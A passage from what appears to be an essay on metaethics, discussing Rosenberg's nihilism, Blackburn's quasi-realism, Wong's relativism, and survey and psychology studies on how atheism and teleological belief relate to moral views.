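Rosenberg calls his nihilism "nice" because he thinks natural selection made most people cooperative and kind, and that they will stay that way whatever philosophers tell them. This prediction about behaviour may well be true, but it only lets him say that cruel people are unusual. As a nihilist, he can't consistently add that it is better to be nice than cruel.

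Rosenberg also starts from a much stronger claim than materialism. He denies that thoughts are really *about* anything, because physics describes no such relation. In *Truth, Transcendence, and the Good*, Bourke argues that anyone who discards values because science can't pick them out precisely will have to discard belief, meaning and truth as well, and he thinks that is too much to give up. Rosenberg is willing to give up most of it. Ben doesn't have to, because a materialist can hold that beliefs, debts and illnesses are real even though physics doesn't mention them.

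### Blackburn on moral truth

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn agrees with Hume that moral judgements express attitudes. On this view, which philosophers call expressivism, Ben expresses disapproval when he says that the heir did wrong, rather than describing a special moral fact. In *Spreading the Word* (1984) and later books, Blackburn tries to show that people who begin with attitudes can still earn the right to talk as realists do, including by calling moral claims true. He calls this project quasi-realism.

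He begins with the word "true". "It is true that snow is white" adds little or nothing to "Snow is white", and "It is true that the heir did wrong" likewise adds little to "The heir did wrong". So anyone prepared to say that the heir did wrong can also say that it is true that he did.

Blackburn then considers whether wrongness depends on what people think. Suppose everyone, including Ben, came to approve of abandoning the sick. Ben judges that imagined world by his current attitudes. His brother would suffer just as much there, so Ben disapproves of abandoning him there too and says it would still be wrong. Ben's disapproval explains why he makes this judgement, but he thinks the act is wrong because of the brother's suffering and the broken promise. This separates Blackburn from the subjectivist, who thinks that what the heir ought to do depends on the heir's own attitudes.

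Ben can even say that he might be mistaken. He knows he has changed his mind before, after learning new facts or paying attention to someone he had ignored. When he says "I may be wrong about this", he allows that a similar improvement in his knowledge or attention might change his mind again.

A difficulty arises when people use moral words without expressing approval or disapproval. Geach pointed it out in the 1960s. Consider this argument:

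1. If it was wrong to stop paying, it was wrong to advise the heir to stop.
2. It was wrong to stop paying.
3. So it was wrong to advise him to stop.

The argument is valid, but someone who asserts only the first premise hasn't condemned anybody. If "wrong" expresses disapproval in the second premise and not in the first, the word seems to change meaning, and the conclusion wouldn't follow. Blackburn proposed that the first premise expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, that of condemning the heir while letting his adviser off. Someone who accepted both premises and rejected the conclusion would then have attitudes that clash. Critics object that this person has made a mistake in logic, which Blackburn's account treats as a defect of character. Blackburn and other expressivists have offered more elaborate solutions, and philosophers still disagree about whether any works.

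If some solution works, Ben can say more about Caligula than Street can. He can say that torture is wrong, that this is true, and that Caligula's approval makes no difference. He can even say that Caligula has a reason to stop, since on Blackburn's approach this too expresses an attitude. Anna will complain that Ben uses her words without their meaning. If Blackburn asked her what was missing, her best answer would be that she wanted reason to favour the kind person over the cruel one. Blackburn, like Hume, doesn't claim that it does, and he doesn't think better reasoning would have shown Caligula that he was wrong.

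### Wong's limits on relativism

Critics accuse relativists of being nihilists without admitting it. Bourke gives relativists two options. They can say that the same moral statement can be both true and false, but then there is no moral truth. Or they can say that moral statements are true only within a culture and that outsiders can't understand them, but then cultures must be isolated from one another. Real cultures aren't isolated, since people constantly translate, borrow and revise one another's ideas.

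The American philosopher David Wong defends a relativism that avoids both options. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he argues that human beings developed morality to help them cooperate by settling conflicts between them, and to help each person order their own conflicting desires and find a worthwhile way to live. Human needs and motives are much the same everywhere, so not every moral code can do both.

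For example, people care about themselves as well as others, and few will keep helping those who never help them. Wong therefore thinks that every adequate morality must include some duty to return good for good. He also holds that people's acceptance of a morality must not depend on falsehoods. A code that keeps slaves obedient by teaching them that they are naturally inferior fails this test, even if the society runs smoothly.

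Wong still thinks that more than one morality can be adequate, and that no further fact makes one of them the single true morality. For example, some traditions, such as Confucianism, put family and community first, while others give more weight to individual rights. People who understand a different tradition well may come to feel what he calls moral ambivalence. They keep their own priorities but can see how a reasonable person could have different ones.

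Outsiders can understand such a morality, and a statement can be true by one code and false by another without contradiction, just as "You must drive on the left" is true in Britain and false in France. Wong's claim that several codes are adequate and some aren't is substantive, even if Bourke might call the point about contradiction a platitude.

Wong can therefore criticise the heir's town. A code that lets people abandon sick relatives whenever it suits them, even after promising to support them, would have trouble sustaining cooperation among creatures who all fall ill. But suppose the heir had kept his promise and his brother then asked him to give up his career and come home. A family-centred morality might require him to go, while a rights-centred one might leave the choice to him. Anna thinks there must be a correct answer, but Wong doesn't.

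Wong's theory assigns functions to morality rather than to human beings, and these functions come from the needs that led people to develop morality. A materialist can accept them as easily as the function of a watch. Anna may object that Wong assumes too much by including worthwhile lives among these functions, since the heir thinks his life was already worthwhile. Wong could drop this function and keep cooperation, but then fewer moral codes would count as inadequate. The heir can also ask why he should follow an adequate morality when cheating suits him. Wong replies that moral reasons must fit motives that human beings generally have, though not necessarily those of each individual. Wong can then say that the heir had a reason to pay, but an heir who lacks the usual motives may not see why other people's motives should matter.

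### What philosophers and nonbelievers think

Few philosophers seem to believe that they must choose between a natural purpose and nihilism. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a late 2020 survey of philosophers who mostly worked in English-speaking countries or published in English. Of the 7,685 invited, 1,785 completed the survey. The percentages below include people who only leaned towards a view, and leave out those who skipped the question or said they didn't know enough about it.

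| View | Share of those who answered | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 62.1% | 1,067 |
| Moral anti-realism | 26.1% | 449 |
| Atheism | 66.9% | 1,185 |
| Physicalism about the mind | 51.9% | 900 |

At least 467 people must have been both atheists and moral realists, because 1,067 and 1,185 add up to 467 more than the total. By the same reasoning, at least 182 were both physicalists and moral realists. Only 5.3% of the roughly 1,000 people who answered a more detailed question favoured error theory.

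This shows that many philosophers combine these views, but they may be wrong to do so. Bourget and Chalmers don't treat the results as a guide to what's true, since it isn't clear that philosophers tend to converge on the truth. They also didn't ask about natural purposes. Nearly 39% of those who answered a question about practical reason preferred an Aristotelian view, but someone can follow Aristotle on how to deliberate without believing in final causes.

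Many people expect nonbelievers to behave badly. In the *Everything Is Permitted?* experiments, Americans who read about someone committing an immoral act readily assumed that the person was an atheist. Even atheists made this assumption. In *The amoral atheist?*, Ståhl (2021) tested whether nonbelievers have different moral values. In two online studies of 429 Americans, he found no link between how religious people were and how willing they said they were to act unethically to get ahead.

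He then surveyed 4,193 people in the United States and Sweden, one of the world's least religious countries. In both countries, people who didn't believe in God cared less about loyalty, authority and sanctity. Disbelief accounted for 11% to 13% of the variation in how much people valued these things, but less than 1% of the variation in how much they valued care and fairness. Nonbelievers were also somewhat more likely to judge actions by their consequences.

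So nonbelievers seem to have much the same grounds as believers for objecting when someone abandons a sick brother. But Ståhl measured people's stated values rather than their behavior, and he left out those who didn't know whether God exists. People can also reject God without rejecting natural purposes, as Foot did. She was an atheist who thought that there are natural standards for human beings. Ockham believed in God but saw no rational ground for attributing purposes to fire.

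The critics can also reply, with MacIntyre, that nonbelievers have kept inherited values after losing the beliefs that justified them. Some of Ståhl's results fit this. People who had grown up among neighbours who made sacrifices for their religion put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity. When Ståhl controlled for this and for how dangerous people thought the world was, disbelief explained only about 3% of the variation in one study, down from 12.5%. Upbringing and circumstances may therefore matter more than what people believe about God. But Ben can use the same result to argue that people's values never depended much on metaphysics. A survey at one point in time can't show whether the values would survive several more generations of disbelief, and no survey can show whether they are justified.

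### People who believe in purposes

People who have entirely stopped thinking in terms of purposes are also hard to find. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), the psychologist Deborah Kelemen and colleagues had physical scientists at leading American universities judge whether explanations were true or false. Some were mistaken, such as the claim that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Scientists who had to answer quickly accepted more of the mistaken explanations than those who had time to think, though they still did well on other questions. Overall, the scientists accepted fewer mistaken explanations than students or other adults did, but about as many as humanities scholars. Perhaps people tend to see purposes and learn through education to override that tendency. The study doesn't show that the scientists believed in final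 causes, since a hurried answer may be a slip. It also didn't test their views about morality.

In the first study in *The Moral Consequences of Teleological Beliefs About the Human Species* (Lewry, Kelemen and Lombrozo, 2023), 101 American adults judged claims that human beings exist for some purpose, such as having children, helping others or caring for the earth. On average, they accepted 43% of these claims. They also judged whether people who don't do these things are immoral. The reported figures imply that someone who rejected every purpose would condemn about 14% of the failures, and someone who accepted every purpose about 38%. Another 87 people judged claims that human beings *do* these things, without mention of purpose, and their answers didn't predict whom they condemned.

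This is some evidence that belief in a human purpose goes with stricter moral judgements. But someone who stops condemning people for having no children hasn't become a nihilist, and Foot herself didn't think that choosing to have none was necessarily a defect. The participants' moral judgements also didn't simply follow their beliefs about human purposes. They accepted claims that humans exist to reproduce more often than claims about any other purpose (63%), yet they called only 18% of failures to reproduce immoral. They accepted 36% of the claims that humans exist to care for the earth, and condemned 40% of the failures to do so.

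In a second study, Lewry and colleagues told 199 adults about invented species on distant planets. Participants judged members of a species more harshly for not doing something, such as looking after their planet, when they read that the species existed to do it than when they read that it had no such purpose. Other participants learned only whether it was immoral for members of a species not to do something. If it was immoral, they were more inclined to think that the species existed to do it, and this effect was larger than the first. Spinoza suspected that people project their own aims onto nature and then mistake them for nature's purposes. If people do the same with their moral views, some of those views came before the belief in a purpose, and people might keep them after giving up that belief.
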